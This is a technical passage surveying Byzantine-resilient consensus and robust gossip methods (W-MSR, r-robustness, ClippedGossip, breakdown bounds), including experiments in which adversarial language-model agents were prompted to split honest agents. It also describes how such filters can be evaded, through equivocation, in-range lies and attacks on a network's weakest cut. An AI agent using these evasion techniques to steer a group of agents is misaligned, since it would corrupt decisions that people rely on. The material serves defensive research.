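In the example of the three generals, the first lieutenant could not tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant was lying. Lamport and colleagues base a proof on this, which requires that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. If a loyal commander orders an attack, the second condition requires the first lieutenant to attack. If a disloyal commander tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, the first receives the same messages as before and so attacks, while the second, by the same reasoning, retreats. This breaks the first condition, because both lieutenants are loyal but they obey different orders.

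Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, give a similar argument for agents that repeatedly revise a number. Suppose A is at 0.60, B is at 0.72, and C is Byzantine. C sends 0.50 to A and 0.80 to B. A has received 0.50 and 0.72, and either could be false. If B is Byzantine, the honest values are 0.50 and 0.60, so A must not go above 0.60. If C is Byzantine, the honest values are 0.60 and 0.72, so A must not go below 0.60. A must therefore stay at 0.60, and B must stay at 0.72 for the same reason. C can send the same values every round, so A and B never agree.

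The same argument works if a group of F agents replaces each of the three agents. A total of 3F agents is therefore too few, so the total number of agents, N, must be at least 3F + 1.

C's attack depends on equivocation. If C had to send 0.50 to both agents, B would receive 0.50 and 0.60 and could safely move down to 0.60, whichever of the two reports was false.

Digital signatures help here, as they did with the generals. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that 2F + 1 processors are enough if messages carry signatures. Agents forward the signed reports they receive, which exposes anyone who sent different reports to different agents, so the honest agents can all work from the same list. They then compute the same median, which lies within the range of the honest reports if most reports on the list are honest. Seven agents could tolerate three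 liars this way instead of two. Signatures don't stop a liar from sending the same false report to everyone.

### Settling for approximate agreement

Exact agreement also takes at least F + 1 rounds of messages, and Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that a single faulty process is enough to make it unattainable when message delays have no limit. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, therefore set an easier goal, in which agents start with real numbers and need only finish with values close to one another. This is possible even without a limit on delays.

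In Dolev and colleagues' method for complete networks, as LeBlanc and colleagues describe it, each agent ignores the F largest and F smallest values it receives and moves to the average of a selection of the rest. The agents repeat this until their values are close enough. How fast they converge depends on the proportion of faulty agents, and Dolev and colleagues proved that no algorithm of the same form converges faster. Later researchers called this family of methods Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (MSR) algorithms.

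### One round of W-MSR

LeBlanc and colleagues adapted MSR to networks in which agents hear only from their neighbours. In their version, W-MSR (the W stands for "weighted"), each honest agent does the following in every round:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It looks at the values above its own and discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It looks at the values below its own and discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
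4. It averages the remaining values with its own and adopts the result.

The average can be weighted, as long as no weight falls below some fixed positive number. An agent never discards its own value, although it could under the older MSR rule. It needs to know F, but not the shape of the network or which agents are adversarial.

In the code review, five honest agents start between 0.60 and 0.72 and two liars report 0. With F = 2, equal weights and a complete network, the first round goes like this:

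| Agent's value | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0, 0, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 | 0.623 |
| 0.62 | 0, 0, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 | 0.623 |
| 0.65 | 0, 0, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 | 0.623 |
| 0.70 | 0, 0, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.643 |
| 0.72 | 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.658 |

Plain averaging would have moved all five agents to 0.47 in this round and towards 0 in later rounds. With the filter, the three lower agents stay where they are, the other two move down to match them, and the group settles at 0.623. The code runs. A central aggregator that dropped the two highest and two lowest of the seven reports would also get 0.623.

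The liars cannot move an honest agent's value outside the range of honest values. If an agent uses a liar's report that is higher than every honest value, it must already have discarded F reports at least as high, and those must also have come from liars. It would then have F + 1 Byzantine neighbours, more than the assumption allows. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the range. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds in any network.

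The liars still have some influence. The honest mean is 0.658, but the group ends at 0.623, because the reports discarded at the bottom are all false while those discarded at the top are honest. If both liars had reported 1 instead, the group would have settled at 0.69. With a threshold of 0.65, the liars could therefore have decided whether the code ran.

Equivocation slows agreement. Suppose the liars send 0 to the three lower agents and 1 to the two higher ones. The lower agents move to 0.623 as before, but the higher agents now discard both 1s and the two lowest honest reports, and move to 0.69. After one round the honest agents are 0.067 apart instead of 0.035. If the liars continue, each further round closes a third of the gap, so the honest agents still eventually agree.

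With one honest agent fewer, the group might never agree. Suppose there are four honest agents, two at 0.60 and two at 0.72, and the liars again send 0 to the lower pair and 1 to the higher pair. The lower agents discard the two 0s and both reports of 0.72. The higher agents discard the two 1s and both reports of 0.60. The honest agents' values don't change in this round or any later one. The 3F + 1 bound requires seven agents when F = 2, and this group has only six. If the liars had to send everyone the same value, the four honest agents would still reach agreement.

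### Networks where the filter causes deadlock

In a network that is not complete, W-MSR can prevent agreement even when every agent is honest. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent has links to the other three members of its group and to two members of the other group. The network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it requires removing five agents. But suppose F = 2, and one group starts at 0.40 and the other at 0.70. Each agent in the lower group receives 0.70 from two neighbours and discards these as the two highest reports. The agents in the upper group discard 0.40 in the same way, so the two groups stay at their starting values forever.

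*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a more extreme case. The network has two groups of 50 agents. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and paired with exactly one agent in the other. Disconnecting this network would require removing 50 agents. Yet even with F = 1, every agent discards the only report it gets from the other group.

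W-MSR needs some individual agent to have enough neighbours outside its group that at least one outside report survives the filter. Connectivity doesn't measure this because it counts the links that a group has collectively. LeBlanc and colleagues instead define a network as r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no member in common, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. The eight-agent network is 2-robust, but the 100-agent network is only 1-robust. If no agent is lying, W-MSR guarantees agreement only if the network is at least (F + 1)-robust.

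The few agents with enough outside neighbours may be liars. LeBlanc and colleagues show a 3-robust network in which only two agents, one in each group, have three outside neighbours. If F = 2 and both of these agents are liars that keep repeating their starting values, no honest agent ever uses a report from the other group. A stricter property, (r, s)-robustness, prevents this. It requires that, for any two separate groups, either every member of one group has at least r outside neighbours or at least s agents across the two groups do. If s is F + 1, at least one of these agents must be honest.

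### Exact conditions for agreement

The condition for W-MSR to reach agreement depends on whether the limit F applies to the whole network or to each honest agent's neighbours, and on whether the liars can equivocate. LeBlanc and colleagues give these results for networks whose links stay fixed:

| Limit on liars | Can they equivocate? | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-total | No | Whole network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
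| F-total | Yes | Network of honest agents is (F + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| F-local | Yes | Network of honest agents is (F + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| F-local | No | Whole network is (2F + 1)-robust | Sufficient |
| F-local | No | Whole network is (F + 1)-robust | Necessary |

The network of honest agents is the full network without the liars and their links. Since the designer does not know who the liars are, the condition must hold for every set of liars the limit allows. Vaidya and colleagues had independently found an equivalent condition for the F-total case with equivocation.

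A network that is (2F + 1)-robust as a whole satisfies the requirements in all four settings, so this is a convenient target, but it is often more than necessary. A complete network of N agents is r-robust for r up to N/2, rounded up, and no other network of that size is more robust. With F = 2, the target is 5-robustness, which requires at least nine agents. The seven code reviewers form a network that is only 4-robust, yet W-MSR works for them because the five honest reviewers form a 3-robust network among themselves, which is all the exact condition requires. If the liars could not equivocate, five agents would be enough to tolerate two of them.

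In a complete network, W-MSR can tolerate just under a third of the members lying if liars can tell different members different things, and just under half if they can't. Which limit applies depends partly on how members send messages. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) note in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* that an attacker can send inconsistent information over point-to-point links, but not over wireless broadcast. Agents that post their reports to a shared log could therefore withstand more liars than agents that send private messages. But everyone would have to trust whoever runs the log, which brings back some of the problems of centralisation.

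Two extensions make the theory more practical. *Resilient Randomized Quantized Consensus* (2017) proves that the (F + 1, F + 1) condition is also necessary and sufficient when values are quantized, for example to whole numbers, if agents round randomly. LeBlanc and colleagues show that agents can still agree when links come and go, as long as the network is robust enough at least once in any period of a fixed number of rounds. In their simulation, about half the links disappeared in nine rounds out of ten, and the agents still agreed, but more slowly.

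### Checking and building robust networks

Finding out how robust a network is can be very hard. The definition covers every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents, and there are 966 such pairs among seven agents and about 1.7 billion among twenty. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so probably no method is fast for every network.

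Two quick checks give bounds on a network's robustness. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) cites a lower bound based on algebraic connectivity. If every link has weight 1, a network is at least r-robust, where r is half its algebraic connectivity, rounded up. This bound is exact for the complete network of seven, where the algebraic connectivity is 7 and r is 4, and for the two paired groups of 50, where the algebraic connectivity is 2 and r is 1. In many other networks, bounds of this type are too loose to be much use. The number of links gives an upper bound, because an r-robust network of any size must have at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links, so a network with fewer than 30 links cannot be 5-robust.

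Connectivity is rarely as misleading in random networks as it is in the two paired groups. Zhang and colleagues show that in large networks where each possible link exists with the same probability, r-robustness appears at about the same density of links as ordinary r-connectivity. For 1,000 agents and r = 5, their formula gives roughly 15 neighbours per agent, although the result strictly applies only as the number of agents grows without limit. This is less reassuring if the agents belong to a few companies and communicate mostly within their own, since such a network looks more like the examples that deadlock.

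Building a robust network is easier than checking whether an existing one is robust. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an r-robust network stays r-robust if each new agent listens to at least r existing members, no matter which. For example, one could build a 5-robust network of 100 agents by linking nine agents to one another, then adding the rest one at a time, each with links to five agents already in the network. This takes 491 links, compared with 4,950 in a complete network. *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2017) describes another design, in which agents sit in a ring and each listens to the k agents before it. This network is at least k/2-robust, rounded up, whatever the size of the ring, so k = 9 is enough for 5-robustness.

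Achieving the maximum robustness for a given number of agents requires many more links. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, worked out the fewest links needed. With nine agents, six are all linked to one another and each of the other three is linked to any five of those six, which makes 30 of the 36 possible links. In large groups, the sparsest networks with maximum robustness have about three-quarters of all possible links.

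A sparser network may be enough if agents forward their neighbours' reports. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) extends W-MSR to reports that have travelled over several links. A liar can then alter the reports it forwards as well as its own, so F liars can produce more than F false values, and discarding F values from each end is no longer enough. Agents instead discard as many of the most extreme values as F agents could have produced. The method assumes that liars cannot equivocate or disguise the route a message took, and every agent has to know the shape of the network for several links around it.

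### Errors and lies inside the honest range

All of these guarantees concern agreement within the honest range, which may not contain the truth. The filter can also make it harder for a group to find the truth. Suppose nobody is lying, but six of seven reviewers miss a backdoor and give estimates between 0.60 and 0.72. The seventh reviewer finds the backdoor and reports 0.05. With F = 2, the other six discard that report. The seventh discards the two highest reports, averages the rest with its own, and moves to about 0.5. In the next round its report is still the lowest, so the others discard it again. The group ends up running the code, and the only reviewer who was right has had no effect on the result. Clipping limits a report's influence instead of discarding the report, so the seventh reviewer's evidence would have had some effect.

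A liar can also pass the filter by reporting a value inside the honest range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with F = 1, with the most connected agent as the liar. Under plain averaging, the liar prevented agreement and drove the others outside their starting range. Under W-MSR, the others agreed and stayed within that range. LeBlanc and colleagues note that the liar could still have brought them to any value in the range by starting at that value and never moving, which their definition of resilience allows.

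How much a liar gains this way depends on the network. In the complete network of seven reviewers, two liars that always report 0.70 get past the filter in the first round and bring the group to 0.688. Reporting 1 would have moved the group slightly further. In a sparse network, an agent that many others rely on has much more influence.

The guarantee is also weakest when the honest agents disagree most. If their estimates range from 0.60 to 0.72, a liar can move the result only slightly and cannot change a decision made at a threshold of 0.5. If they range from 0.2 to 0.9, a result of either 0.3 or 0.8 would satisfy the guarantee.

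### Filtering what language models see

Anand and Pappas tested whether such a filter helps language-model agents. In their experiments with complete networks, software removed the F lowest and F highest proposals before an honest agent saw them. The model then read the remaining numbers and chose its next proposal. The procedure had no averaging step, so the theorems about W-MSR do not apply directly.

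The agents used Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model by 2026 standards. Fifteen honest agents tried to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, and their prompt told them to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. The number of adversaries varied, and their prompts told some to push low and others to push high, so that the honest agents would split. A run succeeded if all 15 honest agents held the same number after the last round.

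With 15 honest agents, the 3F + 1 bound allows up to seven Byzantine ones. Without a filter, however, groups often failed with only two, and sometimes with none. In the main experiment, with 30 runs per setting, the filter raised the success rate to about 100%. A smaller test varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, with ten runs per setting:

| Temperature | No adversaries, unfiltered | 2 adversaries, unfiltered | 2 adversaries, filtered | 4 adversaries, unfiltered | 4 adversaries, filtered |
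|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

More rounds did not help groups that kept extreme reports. With six adversaries, none of the 30 runs succeeded, whether they lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

These tests assumed that the designer knew the exact number of adversaries. Anand and Pappas also tried setting F to 6 when the real number was zero, two or four. Filtered groups succeeded in all 30 runs, while unfiltered groups succeeded in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs respectively. This is encouraging because nobody knows the exact number in practice. The result also suggests that the filter does more than remove lies. With no adversaries and F = 6, it removes 12 proposals and leaves each agent with at most three from the middle of the group, so agents see nearly the same few numbers and can agree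 much more easily.

Individual percentages based on ten runs are not very reliable, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. The unfiltered results with two adversaries also vary between tests, from 10% to 70% at the default temperature. But the overall difference is too large to be due to chance. Across the temperature and overestimation tests, groups facing two or four adversaries succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with the filter and 22 of 80 without it.

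The filter kept working beyond seven adversaries, where the 3F + 1 bound no longer guarantees that it will. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound concerns the worst possible adversary, while theirs pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. The result is also unsurprising because each adversary sent everyone the same number in each round, so it could not equivocate. W-MSR itself could tolerate up to 14 adversaries of that kind alongside 15 honest agents in a complete network.

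The results on a network with fewer links are harder to interpret. Anand and Pappas checked every relevant way of dividing the network and found that it met the condition of Vaidya and colleagues for up to four Byzantine agents. Within that limit, unfiltered groups did well and filtering helped little. Anand and Pappas suggest that the network was robust enough to make filtering less necessary, but unfiltered groups did badly on a complete network, which is the most robust kind. The agents may have coped better with fewer links because they had fewer numbers to read, though the experiment did not test this.

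The biggest limitation is that the adversaries did not know about the filter or try to evade it. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could do so by proposing numbers inside the honest range. That range would be wide in this game, since the lowest and highest of 15 starting numbers spread randomly from 0 to 50 will on average be about 3 and 47. The success rate would not reveal such manipulation, because it measures only whether the honest agents agreed.

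## Limiting how far any neighbour can pull, and how many adversaries gossip can bear

In a sparse network, W-MSR can prevent two honest groups from agreeing, because agents discard the few reports they get from the other group. Even when the groups do agree, the filter can shift the result away from the honest agents' average.

### How discarding shifts the average

Suppose that of nine honest agents, six start at 0.40 and three at 0.70, so their mean is 0.50. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group. Each low agent is also linked to one high agent, and each high agent to two low agents. With F = 1, each low agent receives one report of 0.70 and discards it. Each high agent receives two reports of 0.40, discards one and averages the other with the rest. After enough rounds the high agents reach 0.40 while the low agents never move, so the nine agents end up 0.10 below their initial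 mean even though none of them lied.

Plain gossip with equal weights at both ends of each link avoids this, because in each exchange one agent's estimate rises by as much as the other's falls. The two changes no longer cancel when only one of the agents discards the other's report.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) shows that aggregation methods meant to resist attackers can fail even when there are none. Agents trained image classifiers together by exchanging lists of model parameters over a "dumbbell" network, two fully linked groups joined by a single link. They combined the lists using a trimmed mean or a geometric median (a version of the median for lists of numbers). When both groups had similar data, averaging the models within one group gave over 80% accuracy, but averaging all the models gave less than 30% because the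 two groups had settled on different solutions. In another test, one group had only images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. Accuracy with the same methods stuck at 50% because the agent at each end of the link ignored the one unusual report it received from the other group.

### Shortening a report instead of discarding it

He and colleagues' alternative, ClippedGossip, limits how far any neighbour can pull. In each round, agent i computes

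x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij ( x_i(t) + CLIP( x_j(t) − x_i(t), τ_i ) )

where W_ij is the weight that i gives to j, and τ_i is the largest difference that i will accept in full. CLIP leaves differences up to τ_i alone and shortens larger ones to τ_i without changing their direction. A liar therefore gains nothing by reporting minus one million instead of 0. Either way, it can move agent i by at most W_ij × τ_i per round.

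Suppose every link in the group of nine has a weight of 0.1 and every agent uses τ = 0.05. Each low agent moves from 0.40 to 0.405, and each high agent, which has two low neighbours, moves from 0.70 to 0.69. The six small gains cancel the three larger losses, so the mean stays at 0.50, and the group eventually settles there.

This works because both ends of every link use the same τ. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, analyse such a shared limit and find that it can prevent agreement. In their example, one honest agent is at 1, all the others are at 0, and the liars also report 0. A safe limit has to clip at least as many links as the liars control, which here is more than the agent at 1 has. Only that agent's links join different values, so the limit falls to zero and no agent changes its value.

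If each agent sets its own limit, the honest agents can reach agreement, but some of the asymmetry returns. It is also unclear what limit to choose. The proof by He and colleagues uses a value that an agent could calculate only if it knew which neighbours were honest. Their experiments use a rule of thumb, based on the closest neighbours, that the proof does not cover.

### A general form of robust gossip

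Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, put clipping and trimming into one framework and give a limit that agents can actually compute. Their update is

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) − η F( w_ij, x_i(t) − x_j(t), for every neighbour j )

Each honest agent does the following:

1. It subtracts each neighbour's value from its own.
2. It combines these differences with a rule F, which limits the effect of large ones.
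3. It multiplies the result by a step size η and subtracts it from its own value.

The link between agents i and j has weight w_ij. The method is ordinary gossip if F adds up the weighted differences, and a form of trimming if F drops the largest ones. The step size must not exceed 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest agents' Laplacian. Using the whole network's largest eigenvalue instead is safe and doesn't require knowing who is honest.

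Let b be the maximum total weight of the Byzantine neighbours of any honest agent. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest agent has. In the practical rule, which the paper calls CS₊, an agent ranks the differences by size, takes the 2b-th largest as its limit τ, and shortens any larger difference to τ.

When the values are single numbers, the factor of 2 stops liars from dragging the honest agent with the lowest value any lower. At least 2b of its neighbours are at a distance of τ or more, and at most b of those are liars, so at least b are honest. These honest neighbours each pull it upwards by τ, which is enough to cancel the liars' downward pull.

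In the earlier example of seven code reviewers, five honest agents hold values from 0.60 to 0.72, two liars report 0, and b = 2. The agent at 0.60 differs from its neighbours by 0.60, 0.60, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The fourth largest difference, 0.10, is the limit on every pull, so each liar pulls the agent down by 0.10 instead of 0.60. The four honest neighbours pull it up by 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The pulls add up to +0.07, so with η = 1/7 the agent moves to 0.61.

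Clipping leaves a lone honest dissenter with little influence. Suppose six honest reviewers report 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, and a seventh, also honest, has found a backdoor and reports 0.05. With b still at 2, the seventh lowers the others' mean of 0.66 by only about 0.01 before its own estimate joins theirs. Averaging all seven reports would have given 0.57.

### The limit set by algebraic connectivity

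How many liars such a method can withstand depends on μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the network that remains after removing the liars and their links. Gaucher and colleagues measure the quality of a rule F by a number ρ, which bounds the error that liars can cause in the combined difference. A lower ρ is better. Their method is guaranteed to bring honest agents closer to the honest average if

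2ρb < μ₂

The practical clipping rule has ρ = 2, so it requires 4b < μ₂. The proof for the version that discards the b largest differences gives ρ = 4, which requires 8b < μ₂. A clipping rule that could use the identities of the honest agents would have ρ = 1 and require only 2b < μ₂.

No algorithm can have a better general guarantee than the last one. Gaucher and colleagues prove that if we know only a network's b and a lower bound on its μ₂, and 2b is at least as large as that bound, then every algorithm fails on some network that fits this description. An algorithm fails if the honest agents might end up no closer, on average, to their original mean than when they started.

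The proof extends the earlier argument about three agents who cannot tell which of the others is lying. Each agent becomes a fully linked group of m members, and each member has links to k members of each of the other groups. One group is Byzantine and tells each honest group what that group already believes. Members of each honest group then hear their own value from the Byzantine group and a different value from the other honest group, and cannot tell which to trust. They must keep their value in case the group that agrees with them is the honest one, so the two honest groups never reach agreement.

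In this network b = k and μ₂ = 2k, however large the groups are. With m = 1,000 and k = 1, every honest agent has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour, yet no algorithm can help. Having many honest neighbours does not protect an agent if nearly all of them belong to its own group.

**A complete network.** Let H be the number of honest agents and B the number of liars, with every link having weight 1. The honest agents' Laplacian has H − 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so it equals H times the identity matrix minus a matrix of ones. Applied to any list of numbers that adds up to zero, the matrix of ones gives zero, and the Laplacian multiplies the list by H. Therefore μ₂ = H. Every honest agent has all B liars as neighbours, so b = B and the limit is

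2B < H, or B/(B + H) < 1/3

This is the familiar one-third breakdown point. The practical clipping rule requires 4B < H, so adversaries must make up less than one-fifth of the agents. The seven reviewers, with H = 5 and B = 2, are within the first limit but not the second, so the rule has no guarantee for them, although it works against liars who always report 0. With two liars, the guarantee requires at least nine honest agents.

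In a ring of H honest agents, μ₂ = 2 − 2cos(2π/H), which is about 0.098 for 20 agents. A single Byzantine neighbour with an ordinary link makes 2b equal to 2, about twenty times too much. Suppose ten adjacent agents hold 0.40 and the other ten hold 0.70. An agent at the boundary has one neighbour that agrees with it and one that doesn't. With b = 1, its clipping limit is the second-largest difference, which is zero, so the two halves would never move closer even if nobody were lying. If each of the 20 agents instead has links to its ten nearest neighbours, μ₂ rises to about 4.7, and the practical rule can tolerate one Byzantine neighbour per agent.

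The theorem does not show that every network with 2b ≥ μ₂ fails. Gaucher and colleagues note that other measures of a network might show that particular networks can tolerate more liars, and they leave open how algebraic connectivity relates to r-robustness. They also aim to get closer to the honest average, whereas W-MSR aims to keep values within the honest range. When agents report lists of d numbers, keeping the result inside the honest convex hull by repeated exchange takes at least (d + 2)F + 1 agents if F of them are liars. If reviewers scored code on ten criteria, two liars would require at least 25 reviewers. Getting closer to the honest average does not depend on d in this way.

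The total share of liars can be misleading in sparse networks. He et al. describe a large group A, all at 0, with one link to a group B of the same size and one link to a liar. In the first case, B is also at 0, and the liar pretends to be the gateway to another group at 1. In the second, B is at 1, and the liar pretends to represent a group at 0. The true average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but A receives the same messages in both, so a single liar can prevent A from telling them apart, however large the groups are.

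### Why a trusted server can tolerate more

A central server that takes the median can tolerate liars as long as they make up less than half of the participants. With five honest reports and four false ones, the median always falls within the range of the honest ones. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) states the usual standard for such rules, which allows any fraction of liars below one-half and requires the error to be at most a fixed multiple of the honest reports' spread.

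Most of the difference between one-half and one-third comes from equivocation, which does not work against a single server. A complete peer network with signatures can match the server's limit of one-half, although *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication* (2026) states this limit only for networks in which messages arrive on time.

| Arrangement | Liars must be fewer than |
|---|---|
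| Trusted server, median | 1/2 |
| Peers with signatures, complete network | 1/2 |
| Peers without signatures, complete network | 1/3 |
| Committees of peers (Touat and colleagues) | 1/4 |
| Practical clipping rule, complete network | 1/5 |
| Plain repeated averaging | none tolerated |

Agents can tolerate nearly one-third adversaries without a server. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that below one-third, agents in a complete network can simulate any server algorithm with Byzantine broadcast, a protocol that makes everyone accept the same message from each sender. This takes much more communication than gossip. Tolerance drops further, to one-fifth, with a simple local rule because the rule must set its limit without knowing who is lying. Touat and colleagues take an intermediate approach in which small, randomly chosen committees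 jointly compute an approximate median by counting how many values fall below a series of thresholds. They tested it with up to a million participants.

Signatures also let agents punish equivocation permanently. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) proposes a system in which all honest agents permanently exclude anyone who has signed two different reports for the same round. In a prototype with ten members, three of them Byzantine, all the honest members got identical results. But the system needs a registry of keys, and someone who steals an honest agent's key can get that agent excluded for good.

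The one-half limit with a server is also a best case, because it assumes that the server is honest and that the honest reports are reasonably alike. In an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), ten honest workers each had images of only one digit, and training with a trusted server broke down before a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

### Why more rounds add bias

As in plain averaging, each extra round gives liars another chance to influence the result. Clipping makes the repeated pulls smaller as the honest agents come together, but does not eliminate them. The seven reviewers illustrate this, with the liars always reporting 0:

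| Round | Honest mean | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.658 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.623 | 0.002 |

The final value happens to match that of W-MSR to three decimal places. The mean stops falling because an agent's limit depends on its distance from its neighbours, so a liar's pull weakens as the honest agents come to agree.

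Gaucher and colleagues bound both effects. Let V(t) be the variance of the honest values after t rounds and m(t) their mean. Let δ = 2ρb/μ₂, which measures how much of the network's tolerance the liars use up, and let γ be μ₂ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest Laplacian. A poorly connected network has a small γ. With the largest permitted step size, and with a = 1 − γ(1 − δ),

V(t) ≤ a^t V(0)

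|m(t) − m(0)| ≤ √(γδ) × (1 − a^(t/2))/(1 − √a) × √V(0)

The second bound adds up limits on how far the mean can move in each round. In each round, the mean moves by at most √(γδ) times the current standard deviation. The bound on the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √a each round, so the limits on the shifts form a geometric series.

For 20 honest agents and one liar in a complete network, the practical rule has δ = 0.2, γ = 1 and a = 0.2. After one round, the honest agents' standard deviation is at most 45% of its starting value, and their mean has moved by at most 45% of that starting value. After two rounds, these limits are 20% and 65%. By the time the honest agents fully agree, their mean may have moved by as much as 81% of the starting standard deviation.

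One round of the method is guaranteed to reduce the honest agents' total squared distance from their original mean, but many rounds are not. When γ is roughly smaller than δ, the bound on the accumulated bias exceeds the group's initial disagreement. Agents that only need to be close to the honest average should therefore stop early, while agents that must all take the same decision have to continue and accept more bias.

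### Attacks on the weakest part of a network

An attacker who knows the network can do more damage than one who reports extreme values. In He and colleagues' "dissensus" attack, liars counteract the last round of averaging by pushing each honest agent away from its honest neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues' "spectral heterogeneity" attack aims for longer-lasting disagreement. It finds the division of the honest network that gossip takes longest to bridge, and pushes the two sides apart. The attacker can find this division from the eigenvector for μ₂, the same quantity that measures the network's tolerance of adversaries.

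Gaucher and colleagues tested these attacks on two fully linked groups of 13 honest agents, where each agent also had links to eight members of the other group. This network has μ₂ = 16. In theory, no method can guarantee anything once each agent has eight or more Byzantine neighbours, and the practical rule's guarantee ends at four. The researchers varied the number of Byzantine neighbours per agent from 1 to 11. In one task, the two groups started with lists of five numbers that were far apart, and the agents averaged them for 100 rounds. In another, the agents trained an image classifier for 300 rounds.

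The new attack damaged ClippedGossip, trimming and a third defence more than dissensus and an older attack did, while the practical clipping rule was highly resilient. The methods failed in the order the theory predicted, and trimming failed before the theoretical limit. The researchers also tested random networks of 20 honest agents with different densities of links. The training results are less certain than the averaging results because the researchers ran each training setting once and each averaging setting six times.

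The attacks were demanding tests because the liars tuned the size of their lies separately for each honest agent. Gaucher and colleagues warn that a clumsy attack makes trimming look better than it is, because the filter removes every lie and leaves an ordinary exchange among honest agents.

Adding links between distant parts of a network is a straightforward defence. In He and colleagues' dumbbell network, one extra random link between the two groups nearly doubled the spectral gap, from 0.0154 to 0.0286. ClippedGossip then converged faster, but the trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed at 50%.

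### Random partners and a budget of corruptions

A network has no permanent weak link if agents choose new partners at random every round. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) describes a method in which each agent requests values from a few random peers and combines them with a robust rule. The number of peers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the group's size, and the method worked in image-classification tests with up to 20% adversaries. Requesting values is safer than accepting unrequested ones, because an adversary could send those to every honest agent in every round.

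*Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations* (Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues, ITCS, 2026) also uses random requests but assumes a different kind of adversary. This adversary can corrupt up to a fraction β of the agents in each round and can choose different agents every time. Over a long exchange it could corrupt every agent at some point, as an outsider might by hijacking one agent after another. It has unlimited computing power and knows everything that has happened so far, but it must choose which agents to corrupt before it learns who will contact whom. Any agent can contact any other, so the model does not cover sparse networks or liars in especially damaging positions.

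To find an approximate median, each agent repeatedly requests three random values and adopts the middle one. Suppose a share p of the values it might receive are too low. The middle value is too low only if at least two of the three are, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This is less than p whenever p is below one-half, so the share of low values shrinks with each repetition. If any answer from the 40th to the 60th percentile is acceptable, 40% of agents start too low. With β = 0.7%, and counting all corrupted values as too low, that share is expected to fall to about 6% after five repetitions and 0.1% after seven. Finally, each agent takes the median of a larger random sample, to correct most of the agents that are still wrong.

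For a fixed permitted error and share of wrong agents, the number of rounds doesn't depend on group size. Haeupler and colleagues prove that no gossip algorithm can be faster by more than a constant factor. Some agents will always be unlucky, because the chance of contacting only corrupted agents in t rounds is about β^t, where β is the share of corrupted agents.

The proven tolerance is far below one-fifth. For an error of ε in rank, as a fraction of the group, the median algorithm requires β ≤ ε/14, which gives the 0.7% when ε = 0.1. The algorithm for the mean, in which agents repeatedly average two random values, requires β ≤ (ε/100)^2.5. An error of up to 10% of the possible range then allows one corrupted agent in about 32 million. Haeupler and colleagues did not try to optimise these figures, so the algorithms may well tolerate more. The current guarantees suit very large populations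 with rare corruptions, and offer almost no assurance for a team of seven or even a thousand agents.

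## Pooling beliefs while new evidence arrives

The agents described so far only mix their starting opinions, which cannot correct an error they all share. Agents are more likely to correct such an error if they keep observing the world while they talk, as a code reviewer does by running another test between messages.

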